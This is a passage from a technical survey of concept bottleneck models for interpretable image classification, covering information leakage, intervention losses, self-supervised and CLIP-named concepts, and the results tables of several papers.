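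Localization is harder when the missing concept is correlated with a labelled one. Suppose that half the animals have legs, that 90% of those with legs have scales, and that 90% of those without have smooth skin. Knowing the skin type then leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about legs. A residual that holds exactly the missing concept, skin type, therefore fails the condition, which requires "legs" to add a full bit. A residual that records whether the animal is an exception to the pattern would meet both conditions, but that is a stranger thing for a network to learn.

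The definition covers only the bottleneck, and a label predictor can still ignore a perfectly localized concept. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and correctable.

### A loss with every concept set to its true value

Localization is probably too hard to compute directly when the representations are long vectors. Sufficiency is easier, because a simple addition to the training loss promotes it. The model sets all the concepts to their true values, answers again, and pays a penalty for any error:

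L_int = average of −log f(y | g(x) with all concepts set to c)

The full objective is the usual loss plus λ_int × L_int. To see why this promotes sufficiency, let Z be the bottleneck after all the corrections, and assume that corrections change only the concept parts, so that Z consists of C and R. The average penalty then splits into two terms:

L_int = H(Y | Z) + KL

The Kullback-Leibler term measures how far the label predictor's probabilities are from the true ones given Z. If the label predictor is flexible enough to match them, training can reduce this term to zero. What remains is

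H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C). The model computes R from the image, so this quantity can't exceed I(Y; X | C), and sufficiency requires reaching that limit. In the animal task, an empty residual leaves a loss of 1 bit, and a residual that records the skin brings it to zero.

A residual that records the animal's name also brings it to zero. The proof assumes that corrections affect only the concept parts and doesn't show that training will keep a concept's information in those parts.

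For an ordinary soft bottleneck, the label predictor f trained with this loss approaches that of an independent model as λ_int grows. The bottleneck has no residual, so when every concept is set to its true value, f receives nothing computed from the photograph. L_int then becomes the average of L_Y(f(c), y), the loss that independent training uses to fit f. As λ_int grows, this term outweighs everything else that affects f.

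The equivalence is exact only for f. If the rest of the objective is joint, the task error still reaches the encoder through f, and the encoder can still learn to leak information. That probably happened on AwA2 with nine concepts, where joint soft models trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones at first but lost accuracy as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes RandInt as an approximation of the same loss, though a loose one. With 22 concepts, each set to its true value with probability 0.25, the chance of setting all of them at once is less than one in ten trillion. RandInt therefore trains the model almost entirely on partial corrections. L_int needs one more pass through the label predictor, which made training a concept embedding model take about 10% longer.

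### Why a concept might stay in its own place

Espinosa Zarlenga attributes localization to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to favour simpler solutions among those that fit equally well. With L_int, the true value of "legs" is always in the same part of the bottleneck. The label predictor can read it there, so the residual only has to encode the skin. Alternatively, the encoder can detect legs for the concept score and encode them again in the residual, where the label predictor learns to read them. Both solutions classify every animal correctly, but the first requires less of the encoder, so training should favour it.

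The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took a network with no penalty for failing to match the concept labels, chose 22 units in a late layer, and set them to the true concept values when computing L_int. Training used the concept labels only for these corrections, yet the units came to predict their concepts from the image with an average AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5.

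Simplicity may not always be enough. The SUN dataset has 717 kinds of scene with about 20 photographs each, so a side channel can easily memorise the training images. For some models on this dataset, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the side channel's units at random during training to encourage the label predictor to use the concepts.

The paper's main comparison uses a hybrid model with 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones, trained with λ_int = 5. It identified 73.3% of the CUB birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent model, and predicted the concepts about equally well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). To check whether the two models use concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained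 without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

The hybrid therefore ranks the concepts much as the independent model does. The ranking is weaker evidence of how much the hybrid's answers depend on the concepts, because five hundred unlabelled units with small weights can together outweigh five concepts, especially as concept values lie between 0 and 1 and the unlabelled units have no such limit. Something beyond the concept labels must account for the 26 extra points of accuracy.

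### Fixed vectors with a limited addition

StaticCEM, a model presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, limits how much extra information enters the bottleneck. It builds on vector quantization, which replaces each vector a network computes with the closest entry in a short learned list, so many different inputs get the same vector. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* uses this technique to learn concept vectors from yes-or-no labels, and these vectors stay fixed across images. If the model predicts that a lizard and a salamander both have legs, they get the same vector for "legs", so the label predictor can't use that vector to tell them apart.

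Fixed vectors alone would lower accuracy again, so StaticCEM adds a limited amount of information about the image through a dot-product projection. A dot product turns two vectors into one number, so it can carry less information than a freely computed vector. An information bottleneck controls the trade-off between accuracy and the amount of image information added. The paper reports accuracy that matches or exceeds the best existing methods.

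The paper also calls the extra information benign leakage, but uses the term differently. It means that StaticCEM leaks little enough to keep most of the properties of a concept bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition allows any amount of leakage, provided that it stays out of the part a correction changes. Even a small amount can decide the answer, as it did for the crow and the raven, where a single bit separated the species.

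### What a reader can still reconstruct

The main objection to all these models is that the list of concepts no longer accounts for the answer. A user of the animal model sees a high probability of legs and the answer "lizard", but can't tell why the model ruled out a salamander. It may have detected scales, or sand rather than the pond expected with a salamander. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) see concept models as promising for high-risk uses, but warn that leakage lets these models exploit unintended information. Their case study is concept embedding models.

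Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage but with incomplete concepts can't explain what separates a lizard from a salamander either, because none of its concepts describes the difference. Both models explain part of the task, as human experts often do, but the leaky one predicts correctly far more often. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that critics rarely define "less interpretable" in a testable way. By the usual measures, such as concept accuracy and the response to corrections, a well-trained leaky model does no worse.

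This reply treats two kinds of partial explanation as equal. The strict model reports legs and gives lizard and salamander a 50% chance each, so the reader can see that the concepts don't settle the answer. The leaky model confidently predicts "lizard", and its list of concepts doesn't show that other evidence determined the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts such as the sand are a legitimate worry, but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Exposing such shortcuts is one reason to use concepts.

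The reply is also weaker if models use the side channel for information the concepts already provide. Debot and Marra tested this by replacing the side channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data, and counting how many answers stayed the same. Many answers changed in models trained only for accuracy. This happened even when the task was adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts determine the sum, and even in models whose label predictors were flexible enough to compute it.

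Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. Flexible models learned to add the digits accurately without relying on the side channel. Models with linear label predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. When judging whether a face looked young, a linear model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty shifted the model's largest weights from unlabelled units to concepts such as "gray hair". A user can also test a single photograph by turning off the side channel. If the answer changes, the listed concepts don't account for the original answer.

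## The view that concepts can be learned without concept labels

Most of the models described so far learn from concept labels, which someone has to choose and pay for. A list of concepts written in advance can also omit some that matter. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. A dermatologist listing the features of skin cancer would be unlikely to include "orange circular marker". Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) obtained that phrase in *S²COPE* using a method that needs no concept labels.

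On this view, the structure of the data should shape the concepts, and people should name them afterwards. The models are trained with a self-supervised objective computed from the images themselves, usually combined with the class labels of the task. Sinha and Zhang note that these models need no annotators, but that nobody controls what the units learn and users have to work out what each one means. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled images alone can't determine the right concepts, so every method here relies on some further constraint.

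### Reconstructing the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, introduced the design that most later work modifies. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) has a concept encoder h and a second network θ, which computes how much each concept counts for the image at hand. The score for an answer is

f(x) = Σ θ_i(x) h_i(x)

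Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the concepts to preserve the relevant information in the image, overlap little, and be understandable. To preserve information, they train a decoder to rebuild the image from the concepts. To reduce overlap, they add a penalty that keeps most concept values near zero. They have no loss for understandability, and instead show a person the training images on which each concept has its highest values.

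Apart from that sparsity penalty, training minimises

L_Y + λ ‖∇f(x) − Σ θ_i(x) ∇h_i(x)‖ + ξ L_rec

where L_rec is the reconstruction error. By the product rule, the middle term is the size of Σ h_i(x) ∇θ_i(x), the part of any change in the score that comes from the weights moving. If it is small, the weights act like fixed coefficients for similar images, and a reader can take θ_i as the importance of concept i.

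On handwritten digits, the model was 99.1% accurate without the middle term and 98.7% accurate with it at the strongest setting tested. One concept responded to the diagonal strokes of 7s and another to stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.6%, and the concepts mostly followed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The model mistook a deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error.

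SENN isn't a strict bottleneck, because θ, the larger of the two networks in these experiments, receives the whole image. If every concept value were stuck at 1, θ could still classify images by itself. The middle term discourages this but doesn't prevent it, so the weights can act as a side channel.

Reconstruction also conflicts with the view that a concept should encode only the information in its label. It trains the concepts to encode as much information about the image as possible, which the minimal models of Almudévar and colleagues are trained to avoid.

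### Predicting how far an image has been turned

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) keeps the decoder but drops the network θ. An ordinary classifier predicts the class, and a layer beside it computes concepts from the same image features. A fidelity loss trains a small second classifier, which uses only the concepts, to match the main classifier's predictions.

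They then add a self-supervised task. The computer turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and another small network has to identify the angle r from the concept values:

L_rot = −log p(r | concepts)

To recognise that a horse is upside down, the concepts must hold something about how horses normally look. The full loss is L_Y + α L_rec + β L_fid + γ L_rot. Sarkar and colleagues trained the model with and without the rotation task:

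| Dataset | Main classifier, without | Main classifier, with | Concepts alone, without | Concepts alone, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| ImageNet | 65.1% | 64.8% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| AwA2 | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| CUB | 63.1% | 61.9% | 61.5% | 61.8% |

Predictions from the concepts improved by less than half a percentage point on three of the datasets. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the gain was either 0.6 or 1.6 points, because the paper gives the figure without rotation as 59.73% in one place and 58.73% in another. Differences this small could come from the random starting point of training.

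The decoder seems to matter more. Without it, the images with the highest values for a CIFAR-10 concept had no obvious theme. With it, each of the ten concepts matched one of the ten classes, such as cats or frogs. These concepts are easy to name, but a concept that means "frog" doesn't explain why the model predicted "frog". With 15 concepts, the model learned duplicate concepts for horses, trucks and cars.

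The main classifier never uses the concepts, so the explanation can also be about a different decision from the one the model made. On ImageNet, the concepts led to a different answer from the model's for about one image in ten.

### Making images of one class look alike

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) returns to a true bottleneck. Its model, BotCL, learns a prototype vector for each concept and compares it with the features at every position in the image to map where the concept occurs. BotCL then sums the map and squashes the total into a concept value t_i between 0 and 1. A linear label predictor receives only these concept values.

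BotCL can use either of two objectives. One is reconstruction from the concept values, which Wang and colleagues expect to work only when features have fixed positions, like the strokes of a digit. For photographs they use a contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs. They rescale the values to run from −1 to 1 and take the dot product s of the two lists. The penalty is

−log σ(s) if the images have the same class, and −log(1 − σ(s)) if they don't

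where σ is the sigmoid. Since class labels decide which images should match, the method is only partly self-supervised. Wang and colleagues remark on this themselves.

Consider a batch of two crows and a brown thrasher, with three concepts and these invented values:

- first crow: (1, 1, −1)
- second crow: (1, −1, −1)
- thrasher: (−1, −1, 1)

The dot product is 1 for the two crows, −3 for the first crow and the thrasher, and −1 for the second crow and the thrasher. The penalties are 0.313, 0.049 and 0.313, which total 0.675. If the encoder switches on the second concept for the second crow, the total falls to 0.146. Training therefore pushes the encoder to give both crows the same list of concept values. If the second concept responds to the beak, and the second crow's beak is hidden, its value will come to describe crows in general rather than this photograph, which is also a flaw of CUB's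 species-level labels.

A contrastive loss that doesn't use class labels has the opposite effect on the crows. It treats a second version of the same image, such as a cropped copy, as the match and every other image as a mismatch:

−log [ exp(a·a⁺/τ) / Σ exp(a·b/τ) ]

Here a is the list for one image and a⁺ is the list for its copy. The sum runs over the copy and all the other images, and the temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. Suppose a is the first crow's list, a⁺ is identical to it, and τ is 1. The penalty is 0.13 with the original lists and 0.69 if the second crow has the same list as the first. The loss therefore pushes the two crows' lists apart, although the crows may have the same features.

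Both losses depend only on dot products, which stay the same if all the lists are rotated together. The losses therefore can't identify which axes are the concepts, just as images alone couldn't show whether the concepts were size and brightness or mixtures of the two.

BotCL's other penalties narrow the choice. A consistency loss makes the image regions that activate one concept resemble each other. A distinctiveness loss makes the average regions of different concepts differ. A quantization loss pushes each value towards 0 or 1, which rules out most rotations. The full objective is

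L_Y + 0.1 L_R + 0.01 L_con + 0.05 L_dis + 0.1 L_qua

where L_R is either the reconstruction or the contrastive loss.

| Accuracy | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | Digits | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

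The contrastive loss did better on every dataset except the digits. It raised accuracy at nearly every weight Wang and colleagues tried, most clearly on CUB and the synthetic shapes. With more than 200 classes, BotCL was less accurate than the network without a bottleneck.

Two of their other tests are relevant to faithfulness. In the first, accuracy fell as they strengthened the quantization loss. They explain that the soft values also encode things like the area a concept covers, which is leakage. In the second, changing the consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly affected accuracy on photographs, which they take as a sign that quite different sets of concepts can work equally well for a task. If so, good accuracy is no evidence that the model found the concepts a person would use.

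The synthetic images provide a direct check, because combinations of five known shapes define the classes and ten other shapes are distractors. With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.744 for purity, which here measures whether a concept covers only one shape. Its concepts usually covered several. Simple clustering of the image features scored 0.978 for purity but reached only 74.7% accuracy.

### Removing duplicate concepts

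Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, apply contrastive learning to driving scenes, where earlier self-explaining networks gave diffuse concepts. The model predicts whether the car can go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. The method makes a masked copy of each image by using an object detector to find cars, signs and other objects, then replacing everything else with noise. The contrastive loss pulls an image's concepts towards those of its masked copy and of other images with the same action label.

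A second loss, which comes from a method called Barlow Twins, reduces redundancy. Let R_jk be the correlation, without subtracting the means, between concept j on the original images and concept k on the masked copies:

L_red = Σ_j (1 − R_jj)² + λ Σ_{j≠k} R_jk²

The first part trains each concept to keep its value when the background is removed. The second penalises pairs of concepts that duplicate each other, such as two that both respond to traffic lights.

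C-SENN had an average F1 score of 0.618, compared with 0.539 for its predecessor without the two losses. A concept bottleneck model trained on the dataset's 21 concept labels scored 0.610. With the contrastive loss alone, maps of what drove each concept narrowed to areas such as traffic lights and signs. Adding the redundancy loss narrowed them further, for instance to the right side or foot of each object.

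The learned concepts correlated little with one another, as intended, but also correlated little with the 21 human labels. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such concepts could lead to new insights. The concepts might also be hard to use. For example, "the foot of each object" is a location, so a driver couldn't learn from it what the model detected there. Sawada and Nakamura report no user study, and they say that working out what makes a concept interpretable will need help from psychologists.

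### Sharing concepts between photographs and drawings

If a concept reflects a real property of alarm clocks, it should appear in both photographs and drawings of them. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, tested this by training on many images from one domain, such as photographs, and a few from another, such as clip art. Their model extends SENN with a contrastive loss on altered copies of each image. It also keeps a running average of each class's concept values across both domains, and pulls every image's concept values towards its class average.

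They measure "concept fidelity" as the overlap between the concepts of two images of one class:

number of concepts in both / number of concepts in either

If one clock has the concepts "round face", "hands" and "bell", and another has "round face", "hands" and "strap", the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

On two collections of everyday objects, SENN scored between 0.21 and 0.31, depending on the domain, and the new model scored between 0.47 and 0.71. BotCL did about as well, with 0.49 to 0.73. The contrastive loss changed the overlap by at most 0.02, so the class averages and the rest of the design account for the improvement over SENN. The loss did raise average accuracy across the 12 pairs of domains in Office-Home, from 65.6% to 67.3%.

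SENN's low scores are a problem for anyone who wants to give its concepts stable names. But a high score isn't evidence that the names would be right. A model with one concept per class would score a perfect 1, and Sinha and colleagues set the number of concepts equal to the number of classes. The measure also lowers the score of a model that correctly detects a bell on one clock and none on the next.

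### Adding unlabelled objectives to labelled models

Self-supervised objectives can also supplement concept labels. Sinha and Zhang describe a hybrid model whose unlabelled units are trained as in SENN. Its developers expected the extra capacity to reduce leakage. Sawada and Nakamura explain that the unlabelled part is trained with a discriminator, a small network that receives concept values and image features and predicts whether they come from the same image. This trains the concepts to identify their image and takes less compute than training a decoder.

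This gives the extra units a purpose beyond helping with the answer, unlike the spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues tried. But Sinha and Zhang don't list the model among those that prevent leakage.

*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) connects related concepts in a learned graph and updates each concept's value from those of its neighbours. Models without concept labels use two contrastive losses. The first matches an image's features with a summary of its concept graph, and the second matches the features with the updated concept values. Models with concept labels use only the second loss.

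The graph raised the accuracy of one label-free model on CUB from 74.7% to 76.9%, and adding the contrastive losses raised it to 78.0%. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the exchange between concepts. On CIFAR-100, however, the graph without the losses lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 75.7%, and adding the losses raised it to 80.9%. Using the graph with only one of the two losses was sometimes worse than using no graph.

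When Xu and colleagues added the graph and the second loss to an ordinary labelled model on CUB, task accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.0%, but the AUC of the concept predictions fell from 0.704 to 0.683. The second loss may contribute to this fall. They introduced it because they thought the bottleneck lost too much information about the image, and it rewards concept values that distinguish one image from another, even when the two images have identical concept labels.

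### Learning to propose concepts in words

S²COPE trains a vision-language model to generate concepts as text, so they have names from the start. The model generates several descriptions of each unlabelled image. CLIP then scores each description using the formula for the label-free contrastive loss above, with the sign reversed and the description in place of *a*. In a batch of three images, the description "a bird on a branch" scores ln(1/3), or about −1.1, if it fits all three equally, while a description that fits only its own image scores close to 0. Training makes the model more likely to generate the high-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats ten times.

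Xiang and colleagues trained the model on unlabelled nature photographs and then tested it on eight datasets, including CT scans and galaxies. Classifiers were 14.6 percentage points more accurate on average with its concepts than with the untrained model's. The descriptions became generic when the other images were left out of the score, and accuracy fell sharply when the source image was left out. Ten volunteers compared the concept lists for 39 images and preferred the trained model's about 96% of the time.

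The volunteers judged which list was more informative about the object, not whether each concept's value was right. We can't determine this from accuracy either, because Wang and Paschke showed that enough random phrases also recover most of what CLIP detects.

The skin photographs are better evidence for this view. Xiang and colleagues removed the training images that matched the patch concepts, finding 83% of the affected images with few false alarms, and retrained the classifier. Before the clean-up, adding a patch to malignant images that the classifier had recognised changed its answer to "benign" in 75% of cases, and afterwards in 60%, so the shortcut was still strong. The researchers also needed labels for the patches to choose which concepts to filter on, but nobody had supplied the relevant concept itself.

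### What these papers mean by "faithful"

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call an explanation faithful if the concepts it ranks as important really are important to the model. They test this by removing one concept at a time and checking whether the drop in the predicted probability matches the concept's weight. Faithfulness in this sense concerns how the model uses a concept, not what the concept means.

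Sarkar and colleagues define faithfulness as the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts alone. Leakage raises that accuracy, so Margeloiu and colleagues' single x-ray unit, which had become an estimate of the arthritis grade, would count as more faithful than the true concept.

Sarkar and colleagues also measured the distance between learned concepts and human attributes. On CUB, it was 1.34 for SENN, 1.29 for their self-supervised model without concept labels, 1.17 for a concept bottleneck model, and 1.14 for their model with labels. The self-supervised model's distance was closer to SENN's than to that of either model trained with concept labels.

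A more recent comparison, in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable. The method gives each unlabelled concept a yes-or-no value and a vector, and trains them to reconstruct the image and predict its class. A further penalty pushes each concept to be present in a set share of the images in a batch, for example 20%. The penalty applies to the concept's average probability over the batch, so the concept can be near 1 for a fifth of the images and near 0 for the rest, whereas a penalty on each image separately would push every probability towards 0.2.

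They paired learned concepts with human labels in the way that gave the best match and computed F1 scores:

| Model | Digits, odd or even | Digits, addition | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Label-free, concepts from CLIP or a language model | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
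| De Santis and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The new model recovers individual digits well, although it was trained only on labels for whether a digit is odd or for the sum of two digits. It scores much lower on CUB, where the concepts are attributes of birds. Koh and colleagues' models, which were trained with concept labels, reached 0.92 on CUB, though the two papers may average the score differently. The image also determines how much each concept counts, through the concept vectors, so the new model has the same kind of side channel as SENN.

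### Who names the concepts

People usually name an unlabelled concept by looking at the images where it is strongest. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works for BotCL with 30 crowdworkers per bird concept. The workers saw images with the concept's region highlighted and chose a phrase from a fixed list, or "none of them".

| Bird concepts | Found a fitting phrase | Two workers chose the same phrase |
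|---|---|---|
| Regions marked by the researchers | 94.9% | 59.5% |
| BotCL | 87.4% | 53.0% |
| Random scribbles | 21.2% | 19.8% |

BotCL's regions were almost as easy to describe as the hand-marked ones. The gap was wider on digits, with 58% agreement for BotCL's regions and 84% for the hand-marked ones. De Santis and colleagues later ran a study in which 72 participants had to spot the image that didn't belong to a concept, choose one that did, and name the concept. Their model beat BotCL by up to 25 percentage points on the first task and 64 on the second, and participants gave its concepts more similar names than they gave BotCL's.

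These studies show that people can agree on a name, but not that the name is correct. A worker who sees highlighted heads will choose "head", even if the value depends on the head's colour or its size in the picture. The images with the highest values also reveal little about the middle of the range, where a soft value can separate crows from ravens.

Some concepts are hard to name usefully even when their images clearly belong together. De Santis and colleagues describe one as long, slender objects and another as large mammals such as bison and bears. One of their bird model's concepts responds to tree trunks. They suggest that vision-language models could name the concepts, but add that this may work poorly on subjects those models cover thinly, which is where unlabelled concepts are needed most.

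## Concepts named by pretrained models, and whether the names fit

CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it connects many words with pictures. Since 2022, researchers have used it and similar models to replace the person who marks each concept in each training image. A language model can also replace the expert who decides which concepts to include. These methods name every concept with very little human work, but the name may not describe what the concept's value depends on.

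### From class names to concepts in four steps

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from an existing image network, the backbone, and a list of classes. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things people usually see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For CIFAR-10 this produced 177 phrases. Filters then delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases that CLIP doesn't match well to any training image. They also delete phrases too close to a class name, so that the model can't use "cat" as a concept to explain the class "cat".

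In the second step, CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase. The researchers also store the backbone's features for each image.

The third step learns a matrix that turns those features into concept values. For concept i, let q_i be the list of its values over all the training images and P_i the list of CLIP's scores. Training rescales both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry, and maximises the cosine similarity:

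sim_i = (q_i³ · P_i³) / (‖q_i³‖ ‖P_i³‖)

Cubing gives most of the weight to extreme scores. An image two standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 8 × 8 = 64 to the numerator, while an image one standard deviation above in both adds 1. A concept's value must therefore be high where CLIP's score is very high, but training only loosely constrains intermediate values, which can still separate crows from ravens. The researchers then drop any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

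Finally, they freeze the concept values and fit a linear label predictor, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a reader to inspect. For example, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both oranges and lemons, while yellow colours count towards lemons.

LaBo, presented in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022), skips the third step. GPT-3 writes whole sentences about each class, and the label predictor directly uses CLIP's scores for those sentences. According to *DCBM* (2024), LaBo chooses the sentences that best separate the classes and overlap least.

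The main attraction is scale. Oikarinen and colleagues built what they believe was the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts and 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the backbone. On CUB, their model used none of the dataset's concept names or labels and identified 74.3% of the birds, against 76.7% for its backbone. The longest training run took 20 hours on one GPU. With one training image per class, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate across 11 datasets than a linear classifier without named concepts.

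A readable final layer also makes some mistakes easy to fix. Oikarinen and colleagues changed ten of the ImageNet model's 4.5 million final weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. They still recommend using human labels, where available, in specialised fields such as medicine, because their method depends on how well CLIP works in the field.

Later methods try to remove other limits. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) converts existing classifiers into concept bottleneck models without a vision-language model to label the images. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) criticizes the original label-free model for having only one level of abstraction.

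### Finding the concepts before naming them

A language model may list concepts that the image network can't detect. To address this, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) introduce DN-CBM in *Discover-then-Name*, which first looks for concepts that CLIP already represents and then names them.

The first step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's description of an image, a, as a much longer list of values h, most of which are zero:

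h = max(0, W_E a), and the reconstruction is â = W_D h

Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ Σ |h_j|

The first term keeps the information needed to rebuild the description, and the second pushes most values to zero. Each value h_j has its own vector p_j, which is a column of W_D. The reconstruction is the sum of these vectors weighted by the values. The researchers trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a large image collection, without labels.

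The second step names each value. CLIP represents words and images in the same space, so this step can compare p_j directly with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity.

The third step trains a sparse linear classifier on h. In one example, the concepts "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the answer "ball pit". The same named concepts serve every task, so a new task needs only a new classifier. The table gives accuracies with one version of CLIP:

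| Model | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| Label-free | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | – | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| DN-CBM | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |

DN-CBM comes within about a point of the classifier with no bottleneck on all four datasets, although its developers never adapted its concepts to the tasks.

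Rao and colleagues also tested the names by showing people each concept's strongest images. The participants found DN-CBM's concepts more consistent than CLIP's own units and usually thought the names accurate. Consistency fell as the match between p_j and its word weakened, and some concepts with a clear theme still had the wrong name. DN-CBM's concepts also matched human attribute labels for scene photographs less well than a direct CLIP search for those attributes did. The overlap with the labels, as a share of everything covered by either the labels or the method, was 18.3% for DN-CBM and 22.0% for the CLIP search.

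The method returns a name even when no word in its vocabulary fits. It gave the name "bridges" to two concepts, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary fixed the names, but removing the word "bridge" led to the names "prague" and "lisbon". In another example, a concept named "toaster" counted as evidence for a junkyard, apparently because of a corroded surface.

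The names can still be good enough to guide changes to a model. Rao and colleagues trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds when every waterbird in the training photographs was on water and every landbird on land. They then removed all the concepts that weren't about birds. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%, and overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%.

### Comparing machine labels with expert labels

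In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026; first submitted April 2025) tested whether pretrained models can replace human annotators. Every model had to use the dataset's own concept list, so each predicted concept could be compared with its true value. This excluded DN-CBM, which can't work from a given list.

Debole and colleagues tested the label-free model, LaBo and VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM gets its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around a described object or part. VLG-CBM uses the boxes to discard doubtful detections. It can also train on image crops taken from the boxes, so that its concepts depend less on the background. For comparison, Debole and colleagues added a simple model trained on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and an ordinary concept bottleneck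 model trained on expert labels.

In the first of three tasks, on Shapes3D, the models had to detect a red pill-shaped object using 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. In the second, on CelebA, they had to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. In the third, on CUB, they had to identify 200 species from the usual 112 concepts.

Debole and colleagues first compared the machine labels with the true ones. A model's precision falls when it labels absent concepts as present, and its recall falls when it misses concepts that are present.

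| Source of labels | Shapes3D: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising, since its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-drawn scenes differ too much from the images these models learned from.

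Grounding DINO's result on the birds looks too good. CUB's crowdworkers matched the species-level labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, so a detector judging each photograph by itself should also fall well short of full agreement. Knowing the species would raise agreement, and the template for LLaVA's questions, which follows VLG-CBM's approach, has a slot for the image's class. If the pretrained models received the species name, their labels could reflect what the species usually looks like.

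Debole and colleagues then trained the models and evaluated their answers and concepts. In the table, leakage is the average advantage a simple classifier gets from using predicted concepts instead of true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disentanglement is the DCI score used for GlanceNets.

| Dataset and model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
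| Shapes3D, LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Shapes3D, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3D, label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3D, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CelebA, label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
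| CUB, expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB, LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
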